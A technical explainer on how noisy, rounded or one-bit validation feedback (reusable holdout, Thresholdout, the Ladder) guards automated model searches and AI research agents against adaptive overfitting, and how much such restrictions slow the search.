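# How noisy, rounded or thresholded validation scores slow automated optimization

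## What an automated search learns from a held-out score

In automated optimization, a program decides which version of a machine learning model to try next. It proposes a candidate, which may have a new learning rate, a different network design or a rewritten training script. It trains the candidate, scores it on data held out from training, and uses the score to choose the next one. Engineers at Google, Microsoft and other companies have run such searches for years under the name AutoML, and AI agents that write their own code now run them too.

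A held-out score estimates a model's performance on new data from a finite set of examples. A search that uses the score many times can choose a model that fits quirks of those examples and does no better on new ones. Whoever runs the evaluation can guard against this by adding random noise to each score, rounding it, or reporting only whether the model improved. Less precise feedback also hides real improvements, so it slows the search.

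### The loop

In Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (March 2026), an AI agent edits a single file containing the code for a small language model and its training procedure. After each edit, the agent trains the model for five minutes and checks its validation loss in bits per byte, which is roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it has not trained on. If the loss fell, the agent keeps the edited file as the incumbent, the best version so far. Otherwise, it restores the previous file and tries something else. Five-minute runs allow about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight.

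Most experiments fail. A practitioner who described one overnight run for O'Reilly counted 40 experiments. The agent kept nine and discarded 28, and three crashed. The validation loss fell by 5.9%. Karpathy's two-day run of 700 experiments found 20 improvements. Kahn (2026) reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the same 20 changes made a larger model train 11% faster. That is some evidence that the gains were real, but the changes were tested together, so a few may not have helped.

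Searches differ mainly in how they turn past scores into the next candidate. Four methods cover most of the ground:

- Random search draws every candidate independently from a fixed range of options and at the end picks the one with the best score. Scores have no influence on what it proposes, so a misleading score can spoil only the final pick.
- Successive halving starts many candidates on a small training budget, drops the worse half, and gives the survivors more training before the next cut. A good candidate that gets a bad score in an early round is gone for good.
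- Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the scores so far, predicts from it how well each untried candidate would do and how uncertain that prediction is, and tries the one that looks most worth an experiment. It relies on the size of the scores as well as their order.
- Keep-if-better search, the method of autoresearch, changes the incumbent and replaces it whenever the changed version scores better. It needs only the outcome of a comparison, but every later candidate builds on whatever it accepted, mistakes included.

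### Training data, holdout and untouched data

A careful developer splits the data into training data, a holdout and untouched data. The search fits its candidates to the training data and scores them on the holdout, which the developer keeps out of training. Each request for information about one candidate's performance on the holdout is a score query. The developer uses the untouched data only after the search has ended, to judge the final choice. The goal is to know a candidate's true performance, which is its average result over the whole population of cases the data came from. Nobody can observe this directly, and a score on untouched data is the nearest substitute.

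Sources name these datasets differently, which makes them easy to confuse. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses "validation set" for the holdout as defined above and "holdout" for the untouched data. On Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, a public leaderboard shows scores on the holdout during the contest, and untouched data determines the final ranking.

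*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a research agent from Meta, divides the labelled data into 80% for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search and 10% for picking the winner afterwards, and also uses a separate test set. The second 10% keeps the final pick from favouring the candidate that was luckiest during the search. By contrast, the autoresearch loop in *MAGNET* (2026) uses one evaluation set to find errors, choose between models and decide when to stop. *MAGNET* acknowledges the risk of overfitting and recommends a separate test set for the final report.

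### Adaptive overfitting

Suppose 100 classifiers answer yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin, so each has a true accuracy of 50%. On a holdout of 1,000 questions, their scores will scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, and the best of the 100 will typically score about 54%. The extra 4 points are due to chance, so the same classifier can be expected to score about 50% on new questions.

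Choosing the best of several noisy scores also inflates the result with real models. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measures this on 2,047 benchmark datasets, using copies of one model that differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Reporting the best of 10 seeds inflates the AUC (a measure of ranking quality on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) by 0.016 on average, and the best of 100 inflates it by 0.026. The second figure is only about 1.6 times the first, the same ratio expected for the best of 100 and the best of 10 draws from a bell curve. The inflation is also inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples.

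Picking the best from a fixed list is the mild case, because an analyst can allow for it. Suppose someone settles on *k* candidates before looking at a holdout of *n* examples. A standard bound, which Blum and Hardt (2015) set out in *The Ladder*, then caps the probability that any of the *k* scores misses the true performance by more than ε:

P(any miss larger than ε) ≤ 2*k* · exp(−2ε²*n*)

For 100 coin-flippers and 1,000 questions, this puts every score within 6.4 points of the truth with 95% probability.

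The bound no longer holds once earlier scores shape later candidates. Suppose the search takes the same 100 coin-flippers, reverses all the answers of each one that scored below 50%, and has the whole group vote on every question. Each member now matches the holdout's correct answers slightly more often than chance, by about 1.3 points on average. The vote combines these small advantages and scores about 60% on the holdout, although its true accuracy is still 50%. This 10-point gap is well above the 6.4-point bound because the search used information about the holdout to build the last candidate.

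Adaptive overfitting occurs when holdout scores rise faster than true performance because earlier scores shaped later candidates. In *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) argues that the problem starts as soon as a competitor changes a model in response to a score. The model then depends on the holdout, and its public score can keep improving while its true performance does not. The worst error among *k* holdout scores grows only with the square root of log *k* when the candidates are fixed in advance, but it can grow with the square root of *k* when an adversary like the voting scheme has access to exact scores.

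Few real searches behave like that vote. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and final rankings in over one hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Small holdouts can lead to more. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, ran loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and a rewrite is kept only if it scores better. With a holdout of 16 items, the final score exceeded accuracy on separate data by 13 to 20 points, compared with 1 to 5 points for 256 items. Someone with tens of thousands of holdout examples and an ordinary search may have little overfitting to guard against.

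### Three ways to blur a score

Restricted feedback is any answer to a score query that is less exact than the holdout score. Suppose the incumbent scores 71.0% and the search tries five candidates in turn. The table shows the answers it would receive under different rules. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the rounding step (the spacing between possible answers) is 1 point. The last column uses an acceptance threshold of 1 point, which is the margin by which a candidate must beat the best so far to count as an improvement.

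| Candidate | Exact score | Added noise | Rounded | Improved? (no margin) | Improved? (1-point margin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71.3 | 70.5 | 71 | yes | no |
| B | 70.6 | 71.7 | 71 | no | no |
| C | 71.9 | 72.3 | 72 | yes | no |
| D | 72.1 | 70.8 | 72 | yes | yes |
| E | 74.2 | 74.4 | 74 | yes | yes |

Candidate E wins under every rule, as large improvements usually do. Smaller improvements can be misranked or missed. In this draw, the noise puts D, the second-best candidate, below B, the worst. Rounding never reverses an order but creates ties, so A and B look the same as the incumbent and C looks the same as D. The two right-hand columns show one-bit feedback. Without a margin, the feedback shows that D beat C and that E beat D, but not that E's gain over D was ten times D's gain over C. With the margin, C's gain of 0.9 points doesn't register.

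Evaluators can combine these rules. Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism, designed for competition leaderboards, releases a new score only if it beats the last released score by a set step, and rounds it to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the last released score. With a step of 1 point, it would return 71, 71, 71, 72 and 74 for the five candidates. Bertran and colleagues reveal even less, returning a single bit with no margin.

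Even one-bit answers can be exploited. The voting scheme needs to know only whether each coin-flipper scored above or below 50%. An evaluator that reports only whether a submission beat the best score so far is harder to exploit, because the score to beat rises with each success and most later answers are "no". How much an evaluator must hide to guarantee protection depends on the number of queries and the size of the holdout.

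### Errors that stay and errors that average out

Sampling error is one of two kinds of error that can keep a search from learning a candidate's true performance. It is the difference between the holdout score and the true performance, and it exists because the holdout is finite. For candidate E, which scored 74.2% on a holdout of 1,000 questions, the standard deviation of this error is about 1.4 points, so E's true accuracy might be 73%. Scoring E again on the same questions will return 74.2% every time, because the error comes from the choice of questions.

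If the evaluator draws new noise for each query, a search that may repeat its queries can average the noise away and overfit as before. One noisy answer about E is off by about 1 point, but the average of 25 answers is off by only about 0.2. The average approaches E's holdout score of 74.2%, not the 73% that matters. An evaluator can prevent this averaging by storing the first noisy answer and repeating it, or by limiting queries. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes Thresholdout, a mechanism that limits queries. It draws new noise but deducts from a budget whenever a candidate's holdout result differs too much from its training result, and it stops answering when the budget runs out.

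When an automated search subtracts one version of a training script's score from another's, much of the sampling error cancels, because the two versions usually get most of the same questions right and wrong. Hu and Tang show that only the questions on which two candidates differ contribute to the sampling error of the comparison. If the two disagree on 5% of 1,000 questions, the sampling error of the difference is about 0.7 points. Fresh noise of 1 point on each score does not cancel, so it contributes 1.4 points of error to the difference.

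A candidate that wins partly by luck keeps its inflated score for as long as the holdout stays the same, and each challenger has to beat it. This can make a keep-if-better search less likely to accept new candidates, though Hu and Tang could not establish how many real improvements it rejects.

Training also adds randomness, since the same script with a new seed produces a slightly different model. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this noise, but each repeat requires another training run. The research agents in *AutoScientists* (2026) accept a clear improvement at once and rerun a candidate with a second seed only when its gain is small enough to be noise.

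### Two measures of search cost

Search slowdown is the progress a search loses when its feedback is restricted, compared with the same search using exact holdout scores. It can be measured as the drop in true performance after a fixed number of experiments, or as the number of extra experiments needed to reach a given true performance.

Noisy scores can cause a modest loss of accuracy that takes many more experiments to recover. Suppose random search tries 20 candidates whose true accuracies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the holdout is so large that sampling error is negligible. With exact scores, the winner is on average 1.87 points better than a typical candidate. If noise with a standard deviation of 1 point is added to every score, the apparent winner is only 1.32 points better, a loss of 0.55 points. With the same noise, the search would need nearly 150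 candidates to get back to 1.87 points, because the best of a random sample improves very slowly as the sample grows.

This count treats each training run as one experiment, regardless of how many times its score is queried. If the evaluator allowed four noisy queries per candidate, averaging them would raise the winner to 1.67 points with no further training, but it would also reveal some of the information the noise was meant to hide.

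Either measure requires comparing the searches on data that neither has used. Comparing their holdout scores would exaggerate the harm from restricting the scores, because the search that received exact scores had more chance to fit the holdout. Where overfitting is severe, the search that received less precise scores can even end with the better model.

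## Measuring how much signal the scores carry before blurring them

Half a point of added noise would hide the differences between candidates a tenth of a point apart, but would hardly matter if they were five points apart. Before choosing a restriction, an evaluator therefore needs to measure the noise already in the scores and the candidate spread, which is the standard deviation of true performance among the candidates the search proposes. Most of the existing noise comes from sampling error in the finite holdout and from the choice of training seed. A pilot of a few dozen runs gives rough estimates of both quantities, and the evaluator can use exact scores for this without showing them to the search.

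### Sampling error of a score and of a difference

On any one example, a classifier scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If its true accuracy is *p*, that result has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and averaging over *n* independent examples divides the variance by *n*. The standard deviation of the sampling error, called the standard error, is the square root:

SE of one score = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

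With 10,000 examples and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 0.3 points. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared the binomial formula for this error with the scatter they got by resampling the data of three classification tasks, and the two agreed well. The formula holds only for independent examples. Ten questions about the same passage carry less information than ten unrelated ones, so the real error is larger than the formula gives.

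The standard error of a mean loss is the standard deviation of the per-example losses divided by √*n*. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) applies this formula to a validation set of 204,800 sequences and reports that the standard error shrinks as models get larger and train on more text.

A search mostly needs to know which of two candidates is better, and it scores both on the same examples. On each example, the difference between them is +1 if only the new candidate is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 if they agree. If they disagree on a fraction *d* of examples, the difference has a variance of *d* minus the square of the true accuracy gap. That square is tiny for similar models, which leaves:

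SE of a paired difference ≈ √(*d*/*n*)

If two classifiers disagree on 2% of 10,000 examples, the paired standard error of the difference between their scores is about 0.14 points. Treating the scores as independent, each with a standard error of 0.3 points, would give 0.42 points, about three times as large.

The advantage depends on how often the candidates disagree. When Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions, the variance per item was between 0.03 and 0.2, which would mean a paired error of 0.17 to 0.45 points on 10,000 items. Language models that sample their answers also give different answers from one attempt to the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired error is usually about as large as the standard error of a single score.

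Averaging several answers per question reduces this extra noise. Wang uses the example of HumanEval, a coding benchmark with only 164 problems. Two typical models must differ by about 11 points for a significant result if an analyst ignores the pairing, 8 points if the analyst uses it, and 2 to 4 points if the analyst also averages several answers per question.

### Why rounding at the standard error discards signal

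A search that compares models can use the digits of a score that are finer than its standard error. Someone who wants to know how accurate one model is can reasonably treat those digits as noise and round them off.

Suppose the incumbent model gets 9,000 of 10,000 examples right and a challenger gets 9,014. They disagree on 200 examples, with the challenger right on 107 and the incumbent right on 93. The challenger's lead of 0.14 points is one paired standard error. If the models were equally good, the challenger would have a lead at least this large about one time in six, so the lead is modest evidence of a real improvement. Rounding to the nearest 0.3 points removes that evidence because both scores become 90.0.

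Whether a lead survives rounding depends on where the incumbent's score falls between two steps. Averaged over all positions, a lead of 0.14 points disappears 53% of the time and otherwise appears as 0.3 points, about twice its real size. An acceptance threshold of 0.3 points would hide it every time.

Over many comparisons, rounding behaves much like extra noise. A rounding step of *h* adds an error of about *h*/√6 to the difference between two scores, which is 0.12 points here. Combined with the paired error of 0.14 points, this gives a total error of 0.19 points, the same as exact scores would have on a holdout of about 5,700 examples. Rounding to a step equal to the single-score error therefore loses as much precision as discarding over 40% of the holdout.

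Rounding loses less signal when candidates disagree more. If *d* were 9%, as Wang's rule of thumb implies for language models at 90% accuracy, the same rounding would be equivalent to losing about 14% of the holdout.

### Variation between training runs

The calculations below count variation between seeds as noise because the goal of autoresearch is a recipe that someone will train again, perhaps at a larger scale, and the gain from a lucky seed does not carry over to the new run. If the goal were the trained model itself, a lucky seed would have produced a better model, and seed variation would count as part of the candidate spread.

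Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, compared signal with noise on a version of autoresearch adapted for Apple computers. They trained every combination of three changes to the recipe, using 26 five-minute runs. The loss varied between runs of the same recipe with a standard deviation of 0.038 bits per byte. Halving the model's depth setting lowered the loss by 0.353, about nine times that standard deviation, and halving the batch size lowered it by 0.121, about three times. Doubling one learning rate made no detectable difference.

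They also tested a change that only renamed a variable. In 20 comparisons between single runs, a keep-if-better rule accepted the change 8 times, consistent with the 10 expected by chance. The standard deviation across the 40 runs in that test was 0.016, lower than the figure pooled over all recipes. These runs made only about 20 updates to the model's weights, and longer training may well be steadier.

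Larger training runs show small variation, although the projects measure loss on different scales. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.0082 in the loss of a 300-million-parameter model when both the initial weights and the order of the data varied. Changing only the initial weights gave 0.0076, and changing only the data order gave 0.0072. Each estimate comes from five models, too few to distinguish the three values, but fixing either the initial weights or the data order appears to remove little of the variation. The OpenEuroLLM paper reports a standard deviation of 0.0027 for a 50-million-parameter model trained on 6 billion tokens.

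Fine-tuning can be much noisier. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variation between fine-tuning runs was roughly twice the sampling error on a 1,000-item benchmark. The paper had compared recipes on single runs, and concluded that it had reported differences too small for its measurements to detect reliably.

Retraining with new seeds does not reveal the sampling error, because every run answers the same questions. The scores can cluster tightly around a value that is wrong for the wider population of questions. Wang gives the example of two deterministic models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. The second will lead by two every time they are tested on those questions, even though another 100 questions could easily reverse the order. An evaluator has to estimate the seed error and the sampling error separately and add their variances.

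Randomness in the evaluation causes the opposite mistake by making seeds look more different than they are. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) trained agents to act in small grid worlds and then re-scored the same saved weights on fresh test episodes. Evaluation noise accounted for 16% of the variance between seeds for agents with a memory and 37% for agents without one. A pass-or-fail verdict on whether an agent had learned the task was far less reliable. Replaying the validation episodes with new random draws changed the verdict for 8 of 30 runs. Checking for this noise by re-scoring saved weights requires no further training.

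A standard deviation estimated from five runs is typically off by about 35%, and one from 20 runs by about 16%. When 20 runs are impractical, *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests using the fluctuation in scores between the last few saved versions of one training run instead. Across benchmarks, this fluctuation correlated strongly with the noise from initial weights (R² of 0.82) and from data order (0.86).

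Comparing two recipes on the same seed can also help. In 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model in about 100 runs, and gave them a noise estimate that was slightly too high. In 62 of the runs the agents measured the noise themselves, and those runs were concentrated near the top of the results. In 42, they also found that repeating a training run with the same seed changes the loss much less than using a new seed does. The loss still changes because graphics processors are not fully deterministic.

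A gain can also vary less than the scores it comes from. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average score of a 3-billion-parameter baseline varied by 0.5 points across three seeds, while the gain over it stayed between 1.7 and 1.9 points. The gain on a grammar test was less stable, ranging from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

In older measurements, the sources of variation ranked in the opposite order from the fine-tuning result above. Bouthillier and colleagues studied five tasks with models that were standard around 2020, and varied each source of randomness 200 times while holding the others fixed. Resampling the data caused the most variance, and changing the initial weights usually caused less than half as much. Repeating the hyperparameter search independently caused about as much variance as changing the initial weights. The total variation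 was comparable to the improvements that researchers were publishing at the time. Because the order can change, sampling error may not dominate in a new setting.

### Candidate spread

To estimate the candidate spread, an evaluator can take 20 or 30 candidates of the kind the search will propose, score each once, and compute the standard deviation *S* of the scores. The scores vary because the candidates differ and because of noise. If *s* is the candidate spread and *v* is the standard deviation of the noise, then *S*² = *s*² + *v*², so:

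*s* = √(*S*² − *v*²)

If the measured scores have a standard deviation of 0.58 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the candidates' true scores have a standard deviation of about 0.5. If the standard deviation of the measured scores is barely larger than that of the noise, the candidates differ about as much as reruns of a single recipe would, and even unblurred scores are of little use for choosing between them.

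The sample should leave out crashes and obvious failures, which inflate the spread even though any feedback rule would reject them. The spread can also change during a search. In Hu and Tang's loops, 75 to 100% of the first rewrites on one task, TREC, improved on a basic starting instruction. Across all their settings, only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the incumbent. A pilot run at the start may therefore be a poor guide to the later stages.

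### The best of K candidates

These numbers are enough to predict how much random search gains by choosing the top score. Let *m*(*K*) be the expected maximum of *K* draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 2.51 for 100 draws and 3.24 for 1,000.

The top score among *K* candidates is on average *m*(*K*) × √(*s*² + *v*²) above the mean score. Only part of that lead is real. True performance accounts for a share *s*²/(*s*² + *v*²) of the variance in the scores, and for bell curves the same share of any candidate's lead is real on average. Multiplying the two gives the expected gain in true performance over a typical candidate:

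Gain = *s*²/√(*s*² + *v*²) × *m*(*K*)

With a candidate spread of 0.5 points, existing noise of 0.3 points and 100 candidates, the expected gain is 1.08 points. If the evaluator adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the total noise rises to √(0.3² + 0.5²) = 0.58 points, and the gain falls by 24% to 0.82 points. To restore the original gain, *m*(*K*) would have to rise from 2.51 to 3.30, which takes about 1,240 candidates, roughly twelve times as many.

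If the scores before blurring have a standard deviation of *S* and the added noise has a standard deviation of *a*, the fraction of the gain that remains is 1/√(1 + *a*²/*S*²). This fraction depends only on the ratio of *a* to *S*, so an evaluator can estimate it without knowing how much of *S* comes from differences between candidates and how much from existing noise.

| Added noise relative to *S* | Share of the gain lost | Candidates needed to match 100 without added noise |
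|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3% | about 125 |
| 0.5 | 11% | about 240 |
| 1 | 29% | about 3,000 |
| 2 | 55% | over 50 million |

Added noise of up to about half of *S* is fairly cheap. Beyond that, running more experiments soon stops being a realistic remedy.

The formula assumes that true performance and noise both follow bell curves, and that each candidate's error is independent of its true performance and of the other candidates' errors. Sampling errors are not independent across candidates, because all the candidates answer the same questions. An unusually easy holdout raises every score together, which leaves the ranking unchanged. *v* should therefore include only the part of the sampling error that differs between candidates, which is about √(*d*/2*n*), where *d* is how often two candidates disagree. For the classifiers above, that part is 0.1 points, compared with 0.3 points for the full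 sampling error of a single score. The 0.3 points of existing noise in the worked example could combine this 0.1 points with 0.28 points of seed variation.

Hu and Tang tested the formula's central step on real loops. They chose the best rewrite on one part of a 600-item dataset, judged it on the rest, and compared the share of its lead that survived with the predicted share. Over nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 items, the prediction was off by 0.064 on average when it assumed a bell curve and by 0.034 when it used the actual distribution of effects. The bell-curve prediction was too optimistic when a few severely damaging rewrites gave the effects heavy tails. Such rewrites increase the measured spread but do not help distinguish the good candidates from one another.

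### When performance has a ceiling

In the formula, a large enough search always finds something better, because a bell curve has no upper limit. But tuning a fixed set of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) can't do better than the best combination of values. In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) worked out how random search behaves as it approaches this limit.

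Near the best combination, the loss curves upwards like the bottom of a bowl. A candidate is within *x* of the lowest possible loss if its settings fall inside a small region around the optimum, and the volume of that region grows as *x* to the power γ/2. Here γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, meaning the number of independent directions in which a change noticeably affects the loss. Random search samples the region roughly evenly, so near the optimum:

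P(true loss within *x* of the best possible) ∝ *x*^(γ/2)

Adding normally distributed seed noise gives the distribution of observed scores, which they call the noisy quadratic.

They trained 1,024 models in each of three settings. The law fitted the best 44% of the scores for a small language model, 57% for a text classifier and 34% for an image classifier. They then retrained image classifiers at eight levels of quality, 128 times each. Except among the worst configurations, seed noise followed a bell curve with a nearly constant standard deviation of about 0.12 points, which supports using a single noise figure for all the good candidates. The effective number of hyperparameters was about two for image classifiers and one for text classifiers, although the searches varied at least five settings. They could fit the law and project the progress of a longer search using as few as 48 runs.

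Added noise can do less harm when accuracy has a ceiling. With two effective hyperparameters, the law implies that true accuracies are spread evenly below the best possible value. If this holds for all the candidates, and the spread of 0.5 points, the existing noise of 0.3 points and the number of candidates (100) stay the same, a typical candidate is 0.87 points below the ceiling and the search's choice is on average 0.14 points below it. Adding noise of 0.5 points raises that 0.14 to 0.24. The gain over a typical candidate then falls from 0.73 to 0.62 points, or by 14%, compared with 24% under the bell curve.

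However, recovering the loss by searching longer would take several hundred times as many candidates, because candidates near the ceiling differ by far less than the noise. The law covers random search over a fixed range of settings. But an agent that rewrites the training code can find changes that raise the ceiling, and the bell-curve estimate may be closer for those changes.

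## Choosing a restriction and working out how much it must hide

In the earlier example, where scores had a standard deviation of 0.58 points, adding noise of 0.3 points would reduce random search's gain by about 11%. Guaranteed protection can require far more noise. One proof that covers 1,000 adaptive queries to a holdout of 10,000 examples requires about 6.5 points, which would reduce the same search's gain by about 91%. The noise is so large because the proof has to cover every possible search, including one designed to exploit the holdout. Other mechanisms hide different information, and one gives a much tighter guarantee while leaving small improvements visible.

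The worked figures below assume 10,000 examples, 1,000 queries, 95% confidence and typical improvements of 0.1 to 0.5 points. If someone fixes all 1,000 candidates in advance, the bound for a fixed list puts every exact score within 2.3 points of its true value. For a search that adapts to exact scores, *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) puts the worst-case error on the order of √(*k*/*n*) for *k* queries and *n* examples, which is 32 points here, ignoring constant factors. The voting scheme described earlier produces about 10 points of error, because with 1,000 coin-flippers it scores about 60% on 10,000 questions when its true accuracy is 50%.

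These guarantees assume that the result on each example lies between 0 and 1, as it does for accuracy. An evaluator who reports a loss in bits per byte would first have to cap and rescale the loss on each example.

### Noise on every answer

The simplest mechanism computes the exact score, adds new random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and returns the sum. The search gets a number for every query, and a larger σ makes that number less precise.

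The guarantee rests on differential privacy, a property that computer scientists devised to protect people whose records are in a database. A mechanism has this property if changing one record barely changes the probability of any answer. One holdout example can move a score by at most 1/*n*, or 0.01 points here, so much larger noise hides its influence. A little information still leaks with each answer. After *k* answers the total leakage is of order √*k*/(*n*σ), and a candidate built from those answers can score too high by about that much. Leaving out constants, the evaluator has to minimize:

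Total error ≈ σ + √*k*/(*n*σ)

More noise makes each answer less accurate but leaves less room for overfitting. The sum of the errors from noise and overfitting is smallest when σ = *k*^(1/4)/√*n*, and is then of the same order as σ. Bassily and colleagues proved the matching result for sample size, that about √*k*/α² examples are enough to keep every error below α. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) calls this rate hard to improve. *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) states that in the worst case, the required sample size grows with √*k* whatever the method.

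For 1,000 queries and 10,000 examples, the rate comes to 5.6 points. It omits constants, logarithmic factors and the confidence level. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, include all three. If β is the accepted probability of failure, their guaranteed error is:

√( (1/(2*n*β)) · min over λ of [(*k*/(*n*σ²) − ln(1 − λ))/λ] ) + σ · √(ln(4*k*/β)/2)

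Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, chosen to minimize the bound. The best σ is about 6.5 points, which gives a guaranteed error of ±32 points. About 17 of those points allow for overfitting. The other 15 allow for the noise itself, because the guarantee has to cover the largest of 1,000 draws.

Jung and colleagues give a formula that works better when very high confidence is required, but at 95% confidence it gives ±53 points in this case. *Generalization in the Face of Adaptivity* (2021) also states its constants, and at reasonable sample sizes its bounds are better than those from simply using fresh data for each query, which would leave only ten examples per query with 1,000 queries.

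An adversary could cause much of the error that the proof allows. Rogers and colleagues built an attack on a holdout of 5,000 examples and compared the root-mean-square error it caused with their bound on that error. The two were within a factor of 2.5 of each other, even with 50,000 queries.

Less noise can still weaken a particular attack. Noise of 1 point would reduce the voting scheme's false gain from 10 points to about 4.5, but noise of 0.3 points, which random search can easily tolerate, would reduce it only to 8.6.

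### Thresholdout

Thresholdout gives the search almost no information about the holdout until a candidate appears to overfit. The evaluator sets a threshold *T*, a noise rate σ and a budget *B*. For each candidate, the mechanism that Dwork and colleagues describe works as follows:

1. It compares the candidate's score on the training data with its score on the holdout.
2. If the gap is smaller than *T*, give or take some noise, it returns the training score. The search learns only that the two scores are close.
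3. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout score with added noise and deducts one from *B*.
4. When *B* reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. Its scale is σ for a released score, 2σ for the threshold and 4σ for each comparison.

Confirmations reveal so little that the number of queries can grow exponentially with *n*, provided that few candidates overfit. For a guaranteed error of τ, the required holdout size is of order:

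(ln(*k*/β)/τ²) · min{*B*, √(*B* · ln(ln(*k*/β)/τ))}

With a budget of 10, the rate suggests an error of about 8 points in the worked case, but the theorem of Dwork and colleagues does not guarantee even that once its constants are included. They set *T* to three quarters of τ and choose σ to match, and the theorem then needs roughly 1,536 · *B* · ln(4*k*/β)/τ² examples. That is over 17,000 even with a budget of one and an allowed error of 100 points.

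They did not intend these constants for direct use, and much looser settings worked in a simulation. The training set and holdout each had 10,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes, and the labels were coin flips. An analyst selected 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label on both sets and combined them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on an ordinary holdout, although its true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout, with a threshold of 4 points and a noise setting of 1 point, prevented the overfitting and reported an accuracy within about 4 points of the true value. When 20 attributes carried real information, the analyst still found a good classifier.

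Thresholdout suits an automated search less well. A change that gains 0.3 points on the training data and loses 0.3 points on new data can look like an improvement, because the discrepancy is far below the threshold. Large neural networks can also fit their training data almost perfectly. If the training score is always more than 4 points above the holdout score, nearly every query uses up some of the budget, so a budget of 10 lasts about ten experiments. The evaluator can avoid this by replacing the training score with a score on a second validation set, since the theorem allows any estimate to be used there.

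Rogers and colleagues developed this idea into a method called Guess and Check. It uses one part of the data to produce an estimate and a guess at its margin of error, then checks both against a separate holdout. If the check succeeds, the search receives only the estimate and the guessed margin. If it fails, the search receives a rounded holdout score, and the margins for later queries widen more than they would after a success. In their experiments, the method improved on the worst-case bounds by orders of magnitude.

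### The Ladder

The Ladder has one parameter, the step η. It sets both how much a candidate must improve for a new score to be released and the increment to which that score is rounded. The proof measures performance as a loss, so lower is better.

A loss between 0 and 1 can fall by η only about 1/η times. Anyone who knows when those falls happened, and what value the Ladder released each time, can reconstruct everything the search saw. Blum and Hardt use this to limit the number of possible histories, and so the number of candidates that the search could ever have produced. They then apply the bound for a fixed list to all of those candidates:

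P(error > ε + η) ≤ exp(−2ε²*n* + (1/η + 2) · log(4*k*/η) + 1)

The error here is the difference between the released score and the true performance of the best candidate so far. The Ladder's guarantee doesn't cover candidates that failed to set a record, so the results showing that it is computationally infeasible to answer very many adaptive queries accurately don't apply to it.

A smaller step rounds less but allows more releases. With the best step, the error is of order (log *k*/*n*)^(1/3), or 8.8 points in the worked case. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can achieve an error of lower order than (log *k*/*n*)^(1/2), or 2.6 points, even for candidates fixed in advance. Both rates omit constants, and with those in the proof, the Ladder's guarantee is about ±16 points, using a step of about 5 points.

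Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, dropped the separate margin and displayed the best score so far, rounded to the step. His bound gives ±14 points, but the step is then also 14 points. His rule of thumb is 1,000 examples for a step of 10 points and a million for a step of 1 point. The number of examples grows with the inverse cube of the step, so a step of 0.5 points needs 8 million.

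Zheng also found that the error can grow with the cube root of the number of accounts a competitor controls. The same would apply to research agents that share findings if the evaluator keeps a separate best score for each agent. Ten such agents could roughly double the error. The evaluator can avoid this by keeping one best score for all of them.

Blum and Hardt recommend a version with no parameter to set. It releases a score if the candidate's lead exceeds the paired standard error of the difference. That error is 0.14 points for the two classifiers compared earlier, so the rule would release scores for most improvements of 0.1 to 0.5 points. In their tests, a voting attack on 4,000 labels produced only a small bias. They also replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The new rankings differed from the originals by a few swaps in the top ten, none statistically significant.

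This version has no proof, and Zheng found an attack that defeats it. The attacker submits a list of guessed labels, half of them 1 and half 0, and then swaps one 1 with one 0 at each attempt. Two submissions that differ on only two examples have a tiny paired standard error, so the mechanism reports a gain of two correct answers as an improvement. A search that submits trained models can't easily make such precise changes. A related version for regression problems releases a score only when a significance test finds an improvement. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (2016), Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues severely overfitted it on small datasets and found that randomizing the released score helped.

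### The one-bit ladder

Bertran and colleagues' mechanism returns "improved" or "not improved" instead of a score. The evaluator sets the maximum number of queries, *T*, and the maximum number of improvements, *K*, and the search ends when it reaches either limit. An improvement can be any size, so one more correct answer on the holdout counts.

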